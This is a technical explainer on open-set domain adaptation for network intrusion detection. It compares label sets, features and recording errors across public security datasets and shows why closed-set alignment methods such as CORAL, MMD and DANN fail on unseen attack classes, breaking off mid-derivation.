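# Open-set domain adaptation and unseen attack classes in security datasets

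## What is open-set domain adaptation, and why does intrusion detection call for it?

Open-set domain adaptation is the machine learning problem of training a classifier on labelled data from one place and using it in another, where the familiar classes look different and some of the data belong to classes that the training labels do not cover. The classifier should sort the familiar cases into their classes and mark the rest as "unknown". Panareda Busto and Gall coined the term in *Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2017), which dealt with recognising everyday objects in photographs. Network security researchers later took up the problem because attackers keep inventing attacks and labelled attack traffic is scarce.

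Suppose a company trains an intrusion detector on its office network, with each record labeled as benign traffic, denial of service (flooding a machine with requests until it can no longer serve its users) or scanning (probing machines for open ports and the services behind them). The company then moves the detector to a building full of cameras, thermostats and door locks. The same three classes occur there in altered form, along with a fourth that is absent from the office data. An intruder has hijacked some of the cameras for a botnet (a group of compromised machines under one controller), and they now exchange short messages with a remote command server.

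### What the detector works on

A network intrusion detector inspects copies of the traffic that crosses a network's edge or passes between its machines. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two levels of inspection. At the packet level, a detector can read the full content of each message, which exposes malicious payloads, but encryption, privacy and the volume of modern traffic make this difficult. At the flow level, software groups packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol within some period of time, then writes one row of summary statistics for each group, such as its duration, number of packets and number of bytes. That row is a flow record, and its columns are the features from which a model learns.

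Flow records describe the pattern of network traffic but omit its content. The pattern is enough to detect a simple flood, because many packets travel in one direction within a short time. A single scanning flow may look harmless, and only counts taken across many flows, such as the number of recent connections from the same source, reveal the scan. Botnet traffic is even harder to detect. Rimmer and colleagues note that a connection to a command server can look ordinary by itself and be suspicious only for its timing.

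The number and choice of features vary between datasets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists 48 features for UNSW-NB15 and 78 for CIC-IDS2017, two widely used public datasets. When the model assigns an attack label to a record, the detector sends an alert to a human analyst or to a system that collects alerts for analysts.

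### Domain shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test records come from the same joint distribution of features x and labels y. Domain shift occurs when the distributions differ, so that Pₛ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ(x, y), where s is the source domain (the labelled office data) and t is the target domain (the device network). In the example, office workers browse, send mail and hold video calls, while a thermostat reports a few bytes at fixed intervals. Both kinds of traffic are benign, but their flow records have little in common. Background shift is a change of this sort within the classes that both domains share.

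Intrusion detection models can perform much worse on networks they weren't trained on. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on traffic from one testbed of industrial and smart devices and tested them, without retraining, on two other networks. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). All four models scored about 0.97 on held-out data from the training network. With attacks kept as rare as they naturally are in the other two datasets, the models scored 0.18 to 0.28 on one and 0.09 to 0.13 on the other.

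Part of the reason is what the models had learned. The decision tree's most influential feature marked records without a destination port. That feature was present in 40.5% of attack records from the training network, but in only 0.42% and 0.09% of attack records from the other two networks.

In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the running example, training models on the general-purpose UNSW-NB15 and testing them on ToN-IoT, a dataset of smart-device traffic. The accuracy of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) fell from 95.08% on UNSW-NB15 to 38.07% on ToN-IoT. Logistic regression, a simpler model, transferred hardly anything it had learned, despite its 77.79% accuracy on ToN-IoT. Its recall of 99.82% and precision of 77.90% imply that it flagged nearly every record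 as an attack, and about 78% of the test records were attacks.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the network. Hossain and colleagues had to cut the full feature set to the seven features that both datasets share, which by itself would reduce accuracy somewhat. Hakim and colleagues filled in zeros for a group of features that the models had used in training but that one target dataset lacks. They also merged all attack types into a single "attack" label, so their figures mix familiar attacks that had changed with attacks that the training data may never have contained. Still, differences in recording tools probably don't fully explain the weak transfer, because Campos found it even between the closely related CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018.

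### The formal setting

*DI-NIDS* (2022) notes, in a discussion of earlier intrusion work, that target labels are difficult to obtain in real networks, which makes it hard to fix the problem by labelling a large sample of traffic from the device network. Recording traffic without labels is much easier. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition*, call the problem semi-supervised if a few target records also have labels.

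*Open Set Dandelion Network for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) defines open-set domain adaptation formally for intrusion data. The source domain consists of nₛ pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each label yᵢ is one of K classes, one for normal traffic and the rest for attacks. The target domain consists of nₜ records xⱼ, whose true labels are unavailable during training. Those labels cover K′ > K classes, made up of the K source classes and K′ − K classes that exist only in the target.

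The K classes with labelled source examples, including benign traffic, are the known classes, and all others are unknown classes. The task is to learn a function that assigns each target record to one of the K known classes or to a single extra class, "unknown", which gives K + 1 possible outputs. The function does not have to distinguish between new attack types.

In the example, K = 3 and K′ = 4. Two quantities measure how much of the target is new. Openness, 1 − K/K′, is the fraction of target classes that are unknown, here 0.25. The unknown share, α, is the fraction of target records that belong to unknown classes. If botnet flows make up 2% of the traffic in the building, α = 0.02. The person deploying the detector knows neither K′ nor α.

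Wu and colleagues also allow the source and target records to have different features, which is called heterogeneous domain adaptation. Hossain and colleagues avoided differing features by keeping only those that both datasets share, and Hakim and colleagues did so by describing all three of their datasets with the same 16 features, using zeros for the four that one dataset lacked.

### How the two sets of classes can relate

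Open-set adaptation is one of several domain adaptation settings. Yₛ is the set of source classes, Yₜ is the set of target classes, and ⊂ means "is a proper subset of".

| Setting | Label sets | The running example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | Yₛ = Yₜ | The building has benign traffic, denial of service and scanning, and nothing else |
| Partial | Yₜ ⊂ Yₛ | The building has benign traffic and scanning, but no denial of service |
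| Open-set | Yₛ ⊂ Yₜ | The building has all three office classes and botnet traffic |
| Universal | No relation assumed | Denial of service may be absent, botnet traffic may be present, and nobody knows in advance |

Researchers do not all use "open-set" in the same way, and the reason goes back to the first version of the problem, in which Panareda Busto and Gall let both domains have classes of their own. They used Office, a collection of images of 31 kinds of object drawn from Amazon product photographs, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Ten classes were common to both domains, ten others served as "unknown" in the source, and the last eleven served as "unknown" in the target. The learner can therefore train on source images labelled "unknown", although the unknown images in the target show different objects.

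The unknown classes made even the shared classes harder to recognize. Over six pairs of domains, a linear classifier without adaptation averaged 87.0% when only the ten shared classes were present, and 65.6% on the same target images once the unknown classes were added. Panareda Busto and Gall's own method fell from 93.7% to 82.4%.

In *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) removed the unknown classes from the source, because conveying what "unknown" means would require collecting many and very diverse examples. The source then contains only known classes, and only the target has classes of its own. This is now the usual meaning of the term and the one used in the table. *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) still calls it "modified open set", while the definition in *A Review of Single-Source Deep Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation*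 (2020) covers both versions, since it requires only that the target contain some class that the source lacks. The 2018 version suits security better because a company could keep a collection of miscellaneous recorded attacks, but it would not include attacks that nobody has recorded yet.

*Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and colleagues, 2019) went further and required no prior knowledge of either label set. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also allowed both domains to have private classes, and it treated finding the target's new classes and matching the distributions of the shared classes as separate problems.

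Assuming the universal case is not always safest, because a weaker assumption leaves more to estimate. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of cross-domain detection, closed-set methods fail because they force new classes into old ones, and open-set methods fail because they depend on a sensitive rejection threshold. Universal methods fail because they accumulate errors from clustering, from labels that the model assigns to its own training data, and from guesses about which classes the domains share.

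### Neighbouring problems

Several other approaches also deal with attacks missing from the training labels. They differ mainly in the data that they may use.

Open-set recognition trains a classifier on labelled examples of the known classes, without using target data, and rejects unfamiliar records at test time. Souza, Pontes and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Open Set Energy-based Flow Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection*, applied it to flow records with a classifier meant to recognise known attacks and identify unknown ones. In the running example, botnet messages look unfamiliar because the attack is new, but so do thermostat reports, because the network is new. A rejection threshold tuned on office traffic cannot separate the two.

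In open-set domain adaptation, the unlabelled training data include records from both known and unknown classes. Saito and colleagues count this as a main difference from open-set recognition, because a model that sees unknown records during training can learn features that separate them from the known classes. However, the model may separate the wrong records.

Anomaly detection learns what benign traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates from it. It can be trained without attack labels, but it doesn't identify the type of attack. A model of normal office traffic would flag most of the building's devices on their first day. The company could train a new model on the building's traffic, but Rimmer and colleagues report a consensus that traffic from a live network always contains attacks unless someone removes them, largely by hand. Without that cleaning, the new model would learn the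 hijacked cameras' traffic as normal.

Few-shot learning uses a small number of labelled target examples, so someone must already have found the botnet and labelled some of its records. A small number may be too few even for detecting attacks in general. Hakim and colleagues had to add 14,805 labelled records from one of their target networks to raise the decision tree's F1 from 0.170 to 0.638, and one of the neural networks did not improve with any amount they tried. Domain generalisation, by contrast, allows no target data in training, labelled or unlabelled.

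### Why new networks bring new attacks

New networks tend to bring new attack types because the equipment that changes the traffic also gives attackers something different to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, describes this pattern in factories and utilities, where newly connected equipment and newly exposed vulnerabilities introduce attack behaviour that older traffic does not contain. A newly installed system also has too little labelled traffic to train its own detector, so its operators use a model trained elsewhere, just when the old list of attacks is least likely to be complete. Wu and colleagues make a similar case for smart devices, which have little computing power for defence, often go without maintenance and constantly face new forms of intrusion.

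Wang's own method sorts traffic into normal and malicious, with no "unknown" output, so a new attack counts as detected if it is classified as malicious. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but it does not tell the analyst that the attack is of a new type.

A closed-set method would work if two offices faced the same attacks. Similar offices might well do so, but the operator cannot check, because without labels nobody can know that all the target data belong to the source's classes. Saito and colleagues make this point about images, and it applies directly to intrusion detection.

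### What the mistakes cost

Image benchmarks usually treat all wrong classes as equally bad, but in intrusion detection the harm depends heavily on which class an unknown attack is assigned to. If the detector labels the botnet messages as scanning, it still raises an alert, and an analyst who checks the cameras may find the real problem. The wrong label delays the analyst, though, and an automatic response designed for scanning may do nothing about a hijacked camera. If the detector labels the messages as benign, it raises no alert, so nobody investigates and the intruder keeps control of the cameras. Campos therefore treats a low rate of missed attacks as essential. The botnet class is also a likely candidate for being mislabeled as benign, since its connections can look like ordinary ones.

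Sending everything unfamiliar to the analysts doesn't work, because attacks are so rare that most alerts would be false. Suppose the building produces a million flows a day, 100 of them from the botnet, and the detector catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The analysts then receive about 10,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in a hundred is real. Rimmer and colleagues regard this effect, known as the base-rate fallacy, as an inevitable pitfall of detecting new attacks, and say it can make a nearly perfect model unusable in practice.

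## Which attack classes do security datasets share, and which are missing?

Researchers rarely have labelled traffic from two real networks, so they substitute public datasets, one for the office and another for the building full of devices. Which attacks count as unknown depends on the labels each dataset's makers chose and on how later researchers match those labels across datasets.

The table below describes seven widely used datasets. The fourth column lists attack classes that occur, under some name, in at least four of the seven, and the last column lists the rest. DoS is denial of service, and DDoS is the distributed form, in which many machines send the attack traffic. Web attacks include SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form, and cross-site scripting (XSS), which inserts a script that runs in another visitor's browser.

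| Dataset | Scale | Features | Attack classes in at least four of the seven | Other attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (2009) | 148,517 records | 41, computed from 1998 packet captures | DoS, probing | Remote-to-local, user-to-root |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | About 2.54 million records | 48, from Argus, Bro (now called Zeek) and added algorithms | DoS, reconnaissance | Generic, exploits, fuzzers, analysis, backdoor, shellcode, worms |
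| CICIDS2017 (2017) | About 2.8 million records from five days | About 80, from CICFlowMeter | DoS, DDoS, port scan, password guessing, web attacks | Botnet, infiltration, Heartbleed |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (2018) | Ten days of traffic, hundreds of hosts | About 80, from CICFlowMeter | DoS, DDoS, password guessing, web attacks | Botnet, infiltration |
| BoT-IoT (2019) | 16.9 million flows in a NetFlow version | 46, from Argus | DoS, DDoS, reconnaissance | Theft |
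| ToN-IoT (2021) | Seven types of real device, plus emulated ones | Zeek records, sensor readings, Windows and Linux data | DoS, DDoS, scanning, password, injection, XSS | Backdoor, ransomware, man-in-the-middle |
| Edge-IIoTset (2022) | 13 real sensors | Packet fields such as tcp.payload and mqtt.topic | DoS or DDoS, three kinds of scanning, password, SQL injection, XSS | Backdoor, ransomware, man-in-the-middle, uploading |

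The BoT-IoT count comes from the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*, which contain new flow records computed from the original packet captures. Attacks make up 99.7% of the BoT-IoT flows, but only about 16% of the corrected and cleaned copy of CICIDS2017 in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). Proportions like these reflect how the datasets' makers staged their attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how common attacks are on a real network.

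Denial of service occurs in all seven datasets, and scanning has its own class in six. Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in widely used encryption software, occurs only in CICIDS2017. UNSW-NB15 has the least in common with the others. Wu and colleagues counted at most eight intrusion categories shared by the network and smart-device datasets in their experiments. These categories covered 55% of UNSW-NB15 but at least 98% of each of the other four datasets.

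### Unseen attacks inside NSL-KDD

NSL-KDD already contains unknown classes. It is derived from KDD'99, a set of connection records computed from simulated traffic for a 1998 US evaluation of intrusion detectors. In 2009, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues reported in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained 21 classifiers, which all classified the same 86.6% of the test records correctly, leaving little room to compare better methods.

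NSL-KDD leaves out the duplicates and keeps a larger share of the difficult records. It includes 585 of the 589 distinct test records that at most five classifiers labelled correctly, but only 10,694 of the 64,468 that all the classifiers labelled correctly. It has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records.

Published counts of the new attack types differ. *DRL-GAN* gives 22 attack types in the training set and 37 in the test set, and concludes that 15 are new. But two of the training types, spy and warezclient, have no test records at all, according to the counts in *A novel deep learning-based framework with particle swarm optimisation for intrusion detection*. Only 20 types are therefore common to both sets, which leaves 17 new ones, the same number as in *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection Model Combining SAE with Kernel Approximation*. (For the original KDD'99, Tavallaee and colleagues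 give 24 training types and 14 that occur only in the test data.)

The table below adds up the test records for each attack type in *Improving the Classification Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection* and groups the types as in *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021). A remote-to-local attack gives an outsider access to a machine, and a user-to-root attack gives an ordinary user administrator access.

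| Category | Types that occur only in the test set | Their test records | All test records in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | apache2, mailbomb, processtable, udpstorm | 1,717 | 7,458 |
| Probing | mscan, saint | 1,315 | 2,421 |
| Remote-to-local | named, sendmail, snmpgetattack, snmpguess, worm, xlock, xsnoop | 555 | 2,754 |
| User-to-root | httptunnel, ps, sqlattack, xterm | 163 | 200 |
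| Total | 17 types | 3,750 | 12,833 |

The unknown share is α = 3,750/22,544, or about 0.17, and the new types make up 29% of the attack records. Of the test set's 38 classes, including normal traffic, 17 are unknown, so openness is 17/38, or about 0.45.

Most studies use only the four attack categories plus normal traffic. Grouping attacks this way makes openness 0, because every category has training examples, even though the records are the same. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) made this point about KDD'99 in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*. They suspected this was why they could find no earlier open-set evaluation of individual exploits.

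In their own experiment, two classifiers reached 91.1% and 90.1% accuracy when they had to choose a known type for every record, and both reached 91.5% when they could reject unfamiliar records. The gain was small because over 95% of the test data belonged to known types. The unknown share is larger in NSL-KDD, probably because difficult records were more likely to be selected for it, so α = 0.17 doesn't show how often new attacks occur in practice.

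The list of new attack types depends on which file a researcher trains on. The full training set contains three records of perl, a user-to-root attack, but the popular 20% subset contains none, so a detector trained on the subset encounters 18 new types.

NSL-KDD's test set measures how well a detector handles unseen attacks within one dataset and does not represent a second network. Tavallaee and colleagues say the test data follow a different distribution from the training data, but both come from the same simulation and have the same 41 features. In the running example, a botnet would appear in the office while the thermostats stayed in the other building.

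Some attacks are still hard to detect. According to *Improving the Classification Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection*, the features of sendmail and snmpguess attacks are so similar to those of normal records that a classifier may mistake them for normal traffic.

Researchers still use NSL-KDD for this kind of test, although the University of New Brunswick, whose researchers made it, lists it as unavailable on its site. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), 300 of the 1,126 attack records in the evaluation sample belong to new types. The paper presents the dataset as a controlled benchmark and does not claim that it resembles current traffic.

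### Matching the labels of two datasets

Which classes two datasets share depends on which labels someone decides are equivalent, and label names are an unreliable guide. The DoS category in NSL-KDD includes neptune, which floods a machine with connection requests, while DoS in CICIDS2017 includes slowloris, which ties up a web server by sending requests very slowly over connections it keeps open. The flow records of these two attacks differ in duration, packet rate and packet count.

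Datasets can also record different behaviour from the same malware. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (Guerra-Manzanares and Huang, 2026) describes two datasets that include Mirai, malware that hijacks smart devices. MedBIoT records Mirai while it spreads from device to device, whereas CICIoT2023 concentrates on attacks in progress. A detector trained on Mirai traffic from one dataset may therefore not recognise the traffic labelled Mirai in the other.

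"Probing", "reconnaissance", "port scan" and "scanning" are different names for much the same activity. CICIDS2017's "FTP-Patator" and "SSH-Patator" are named after a password-guessing tool and correspond roughly to the "password" class in ToN-IoT.

Some matches between datasets are approximate. *Closed-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) maps five datasets onto a five-class scheme. It places UNSW-NB15's "generic" attacks under DDoS because both produce disruptive, high-volume traffic, but notes that the original definitions differ. It also discards CICIDS2017's botnet, infiltration and Heartbleed records because they lack a stable counterpart, whereas Wu and colleagues report 100% coverage for their shared categories on the same dataset. The two studies pair CICIDS2017 with different datasets and may define coverage differently, but they also sort its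 attacks differently, which matters when comparing their results.

CICIDS2017 and ToN-IoT are a useful example because they roughly correspond to the office and the building. CICIDS2017 has 15 labels and ToN-IoT has 10. The first two columns below give a plausible fine-grained mapping between their labels, and the third gives the class in the five-class scheme. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts traffic between two machines.

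| ToN-IoT | CICIDS2017 | Five-class scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Benign | Normal |
| Scanning | PortScan | Scan |
| DoS | DoS Hulk, GoldenEye, slowloris, Slowhttptest | DoS |
| DDoS | DDoS | DDoS |
| Password | FTP-Patator, SSH-Patator, web brute force | Exploit or credential abuse |
| Injection | Web SQL injection | Exploit or credential abuse |
| XSS | Web XSS | Exploit or credential abuse |
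| Backdoor | None | None |
| Ransomware | None | None |
| Man-in-the-middle | None | None |
| None | Bot, Infiltration, Heartbleed | None |

The three classes in the last row occur only in the source, so the dataset pair does not fit the usual open-set definition. A researcher has to delete those classes or treat the pair as a universal adaptation problem.

The coarsest mapping has two classes, benign and attack. Both datasets contain these classes, so K = K′ = 2 and openness is 0. Backdoor, ransomware and man-in-the-middle records are all labelled "attack", so nobody can measure whether the detector recognised them as new.

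With the five-class scheme, K = 5. Keeping the three unmatched ToN-IoT attacks as unknown classes gives K′ = 8 and an openness of 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. The benchmark that introduced the scheme is designed for closed-set adaptation, so it deletes these three attacks and its openness is 0.

The fine mapping treats password attacks, injection and XSS as separate classes, so K = 7, K′ = 10 and openness is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. This is lower than with the five-class scheme, even though the same three attacks are unknown, because the known classes are divided more finely.

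If a researcher examined the packet captures and concluded that ToN-IoT's DoS attacks behave unlike the four in CICIDS2017, DoS would become an unknown class, K would fall to 6, and openness would rise to 0.40. The unknown share, α, would rise much more. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang report that DoS and scanning dominate the malicious traffic in ToN-IoT, while ransomware is rare. In the five-class benchmark, DoS accounts for 24,000 of the 120,000 ToN-IoT records available for training, so reclassifying DoS would raise α in that pool from 0 to 0.20.

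Depending on the label mapping, the same two datasets can therefore form a closed-set problem, an open-set problem with rare unknown attacks, or an open-set problem in which a fifth of the records are unknown. A result for "CICIDS2017 to ToN-IoT" is hard to interpret without the mapping used.

### Features that do not match

Argus, Zeek and CICFlowMeter divide traffic into flows and summarise it differently, and even features with the same name can have different values. *Closed-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation for IoT Intrusion Detection* tests the two usual remedies, keeping only the shared features and filling in the missing ones, as separate tasks. For UNSW-NB15 and Edge-IIoTset, it discards the source and destination ports because the researchers could not reconcile how the two datasets encode them.

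Some experiments create the feature mismatch artificially. Varghese and Taghiyarrenani (2025), in *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning*, took four datasets with the same 77 features and gave each domain a different random selection, such as 5 features for one and 20 for the other. This tests whether a model can cope with missing features, but not the harder problem of two tools measuring the same traffic differently. It also cannot test how a model handles unknown attack classes, because all attacks are grouped into a single class.

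Guerra-Manzanares and Huang removed the mismatch to see whether any one tool's features transfer well. They ran Argus, Zeek and CICFlowMeter on the original packet captures of MedBIoT, CICIoT2023, ToN-IoT and Edge-IIoTset. Using features from one tool at a time, they trained four common classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other three, repeating each experiment five times. They used no target data for training and did not adjust the models' decision thresholds.

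When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, accuracy was about 0.9 with Argus or CICFlowMeter features. With Zeek features, the two tree-based classifiers were nearly perfect, and the other two scored below 0.8. When models were tested on a different dataset, average accuracy fell to about 0.5 with all three tools. Most models had high recall but very low precision because they flagged a lot of benign traffic along with the attacks. A few combinations did better, including training on MedBIoT and testing on CICIoT2023 with Zeek features.

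Using the same tool on both datasets is therefore not enough to make a detector transfer. The ranking of the tools is less certain. Argus was slightly more consistent than the others, but Zeek's relative performance depends on how Guerra-Manzanares and Huang group the results. Zeek does notably worse than the other two, particularly in recall, when the results are grouped by classifier, but it achieves better precision and recall when they are grouped by training dataset. The paper describes its test sets as balanced in one place and as keeping their original proportions in another, so it is unclear whether an accuracy of 0.5 is the same as guessing.

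The study also estimated how strongly each feature influenced one classifier's predictions. With Argus features, the state of the connection (whether it opened, closed or failed normally) had an influence of 0.115 within a dataset and 0.176 across datasets. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang take this as a sign that connection state generalises well. It may not, because an inaccurate model can rely heavily on a misleading feature, as the decision tree of Hakim and colleagues did with missing destination ports.

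As in the experiment by Hakim and colleagues, all attacks had the same label, so the result does not show how much new attacks contributed to the fall to 0.5.

### Errors that look like novelty or shift

Some differences between datasets come from mistakes. For CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated features and packets, wrongly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps, labelling problems and outdated attack tools. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also reports miscalculated features and wrongly identified protocols.

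Many of the errors come from CICFlowMeter. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that researchers found that the tool misinterprets TCP and that the makers of CICIDS2017 implemented the DoS Hulk attack incorrectly. The flow errors are absent from the raw packet captures, so other datasets made with CICFlowMeter may have them too.

Researchers have since repaired or rewritten CICFlowMeter and run it again on the captures, producing Improved CIC-IDS2017, Improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and LYCOS-IDS2017. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* cites work by Lanvin and colleagues in which such errors substantially changed detectors' measured performance.

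Repairs don't remove every difference. A standard flow meter ends a record once a connection has been silent or active for a set time. Even the repaired version of CICFlowMeter lacks the limit on active time, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). An hour-long video call can therefore become one long record in CICIDS2017 and a series of short ones elsewhere. A researcher comparing the two would see background shift even though the callers behaved identically.

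An error in a dataset can also make a familiar attack look new. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that the FTP password-guessing traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 consists only of SYN packets, which request a connection, and RST packets, which abort one. The client and server exchanged no data, so the records labelled as password guessing contain no password attempts.

A detector trained on the FTP attacks in CICIDS2017 could reasonably reject these records as unfamiliar, but the evaluation would count every rejection as a mistake. If a researcher made FTP password guessing the unknown class, the detector could score well by detecting a recording fault. Such errors are another possible reason for the weak transfer that Campos found between the two datasets. NetSentry replaced the faulty traffic with its own recordings of FTP attacks.

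Simulation can leave more subtle traces. In the 1998 traffic behind KDD'99, the time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet may cross, had the values 126 and 253 only in hostile traffic, while most background traffic had 127 or 254. The field has nothing to do with the attacks themselves, but a detector that used it could flag attacks of any type and appear to have a general ability to find unknown ones. Tavallaee and colleagues note that the 41 features of KDD'99 do not include this field.

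### Holding out a class or pairing two datasets

Researchers create unknown classes in two main ways. They can hold out a class from a single dataset, for example by removing all botnet records from the CICIDS2017 training data and leaving them in the test data. Or they can use one dataset as the source and another as the target, and treat classes that appear only in the target as unknown.

Holding out a class keeps the network, the recording tool and the benign traffic the same, so domain shift cannot be the reason a detector misses the held-out attack. The result depends heavily on which class the researcher removes. Removing DoS Hulk while leaving three other DoS attacks in the training data tests whether a detector can handle a variant, and removing all DoS attacks is a much harder test. Both tests are reasonable, since Tavallaee and colleagues report that some intrusion experts believe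 most new attacks are variants of old ones.

Class size also matters. The cleaned copy of CICIDS2017 in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* has 171,634 DoS flows but only 736 botnet flows, 104 web attacks, 36 infiltration flows and 11 Heartbleed flows. Missing one Heartbleed flow lowers recall for that class by nine percentage points. The study leaves Heartbleed and infiltration out of its experiments.

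Holding out a class from one dataset cannot show whether a detector can tell a new attack from a new network, because only a second dataset can supply traffic from another network's devices, such as thermostats. Pairing datasets therefore comes closer to what a company faces when it moves its detector to a new network, but it also changes several things at once. If a detector trained on CICIDS2017 rejects ToN-IoT's scanning records as unknown, the cause may be the network, the feature extraction tool, a labelling error or a real difference between the scans.

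A researcher can separate some of these causes by combining the two methods. Scanning occurs in both CICIDS2017 and ToN-IoT, so the researcher could train a detector on CICIDS2017 without its scans and measure how often it rejects scans from each dataset. The CICIDS2017 result would show the effect of novelty alone, and the ToN-IoT result would show the effect of novelty and shift together. The researcher could then train a second detector with the scans included and test it on ToN-IoT to measure how well it recognises scanning when only the dataset has changed.

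## Why do closed-set methods fail when the target has new attacks?

Panareda Busto and colleagues point out that, for years, researchers tested domain adaptation methods only on pairs of datasets with the same classes. A method could therefore score well without being tested on records from a new class. If the company in the running example uses such a method, it trains its detector to treat the building's botnet traffic as one of the three office classes.

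### How closed-set adaptation works

A typical closed-set method trains a neural network with two parts. The feature extractor converts a flow record x into a list of numbers z, called its representation. The classifier converts z into K probabilities, one for each known class. Training minimises

L = L_class + λ · L_align

Each training step takes a batch of labelled source records and a batch of unlabelled target records, and the extractor computes representations for both. The classifier's errors on the source batch give L_class. The difference between the two sets of representations gives L_align, which needs no labels. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the sum of the two losses, with λ setting the weight on alignment.

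*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) justifies this design with an earlier theorem. Leaving aside terms for sample size, the theorem bounds target error by the sum of the source error, a measure of how much the domains differ, and the best single classifier's combined error on both domains. Training can reduce the first two, but the last must already be small.

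Methods differ mainly in how they compute L_align. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare covariances, which describe how the numbers in a representation vary together:

L_align = ‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖² / 4d²

Here Cₛ and Cₜ are the covariance matrices of the source and target representations, d is the length of a representation, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Sun and Saenko note that a network trained on this term alone could map every record to the same point, which would make the term zero and the representation useless, so the classification loss is also needed. They also found that the distance between the domains became at least 100 times larger when they trained without the alignment term. Two distributions can have the same covariances and still differ, and *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a later account by the method's developers, adds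 that CORAL may miss any structure that covariances do not capture.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a stricter comparison. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two representations are:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

E means the average over randomly chosen records, s and s′ are source representations, and t and t′ are target representations. If source records resemble each other more than they resemble target records, MMD is large. If the two domains mix completely, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) used kernels for which MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It applied MMD to the last three layers of an image network, which are the most specialised to the source task.

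The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier, the domain discriminator, which tries to tell from z whether a record came from the source or the target. The objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

where θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the parameters of the extractor, the classifier and the discriminator, L_y is the classification loss on source records, and L_d is the discriminator's loss on records from both domains. The extractor and classifier minimise E, while the discriminator maximises it by reducing its own loss. The extractor therefore learns representations that are useful for classification but reveal little about a record's origin.

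A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator makes this possible in ordinary training. It passes z forward unchanged. When the training algorithm sends corrections back through the network, the layer multiplies them by −1, so a correction that would have helped the discriminator hinders it instead. With learning rate μ, the extractor's update is

θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

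Ganin and colleagues illustrated DANN with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, as the source and the same crescents rotated by 35° as the target. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified all the points in both domains correctly. However, both classes were present in both domains, so every target point belonged to a class the network had been trained on.

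### Every record receives a known label

A classifier with K outputs misclassifies every record from an unknown class, because none of its outputs is correct. Its error on the target is therefore at least α, the share of target records from unknown classes. The theorem behind DANN can't guarantee a lower error, because its last term, the error of the best single classifier, is also at least α.

Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If botnet flows make up 2% of the building's traffic, a detector can reach 98% accuracy without recognising any of them as new.

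A closed-set method can keep its K outputs and add a rejection rule, such as labelling a record "unknown" when its highest class probability is below a threshold. However, the rule still has to work on the representation that alignment produced.

### Alignment removes the evidence of novelty

Suppose that alignment succeeds completely, so that source and target representations have identical distributions. Any detector that uses only the representation flags the records in some region of the space of possible z. If that region contains a fraction β of source records, it must also contain exactly β of target records. The flagged target records are either unknown or known, so

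β = α · r + (1 − α) · βₜ

where r is the recall on unknown attacks and βₜ is the false-alarm rate on known-class records in the target. Since βₜ cannot be negative,

r ≤ β/α

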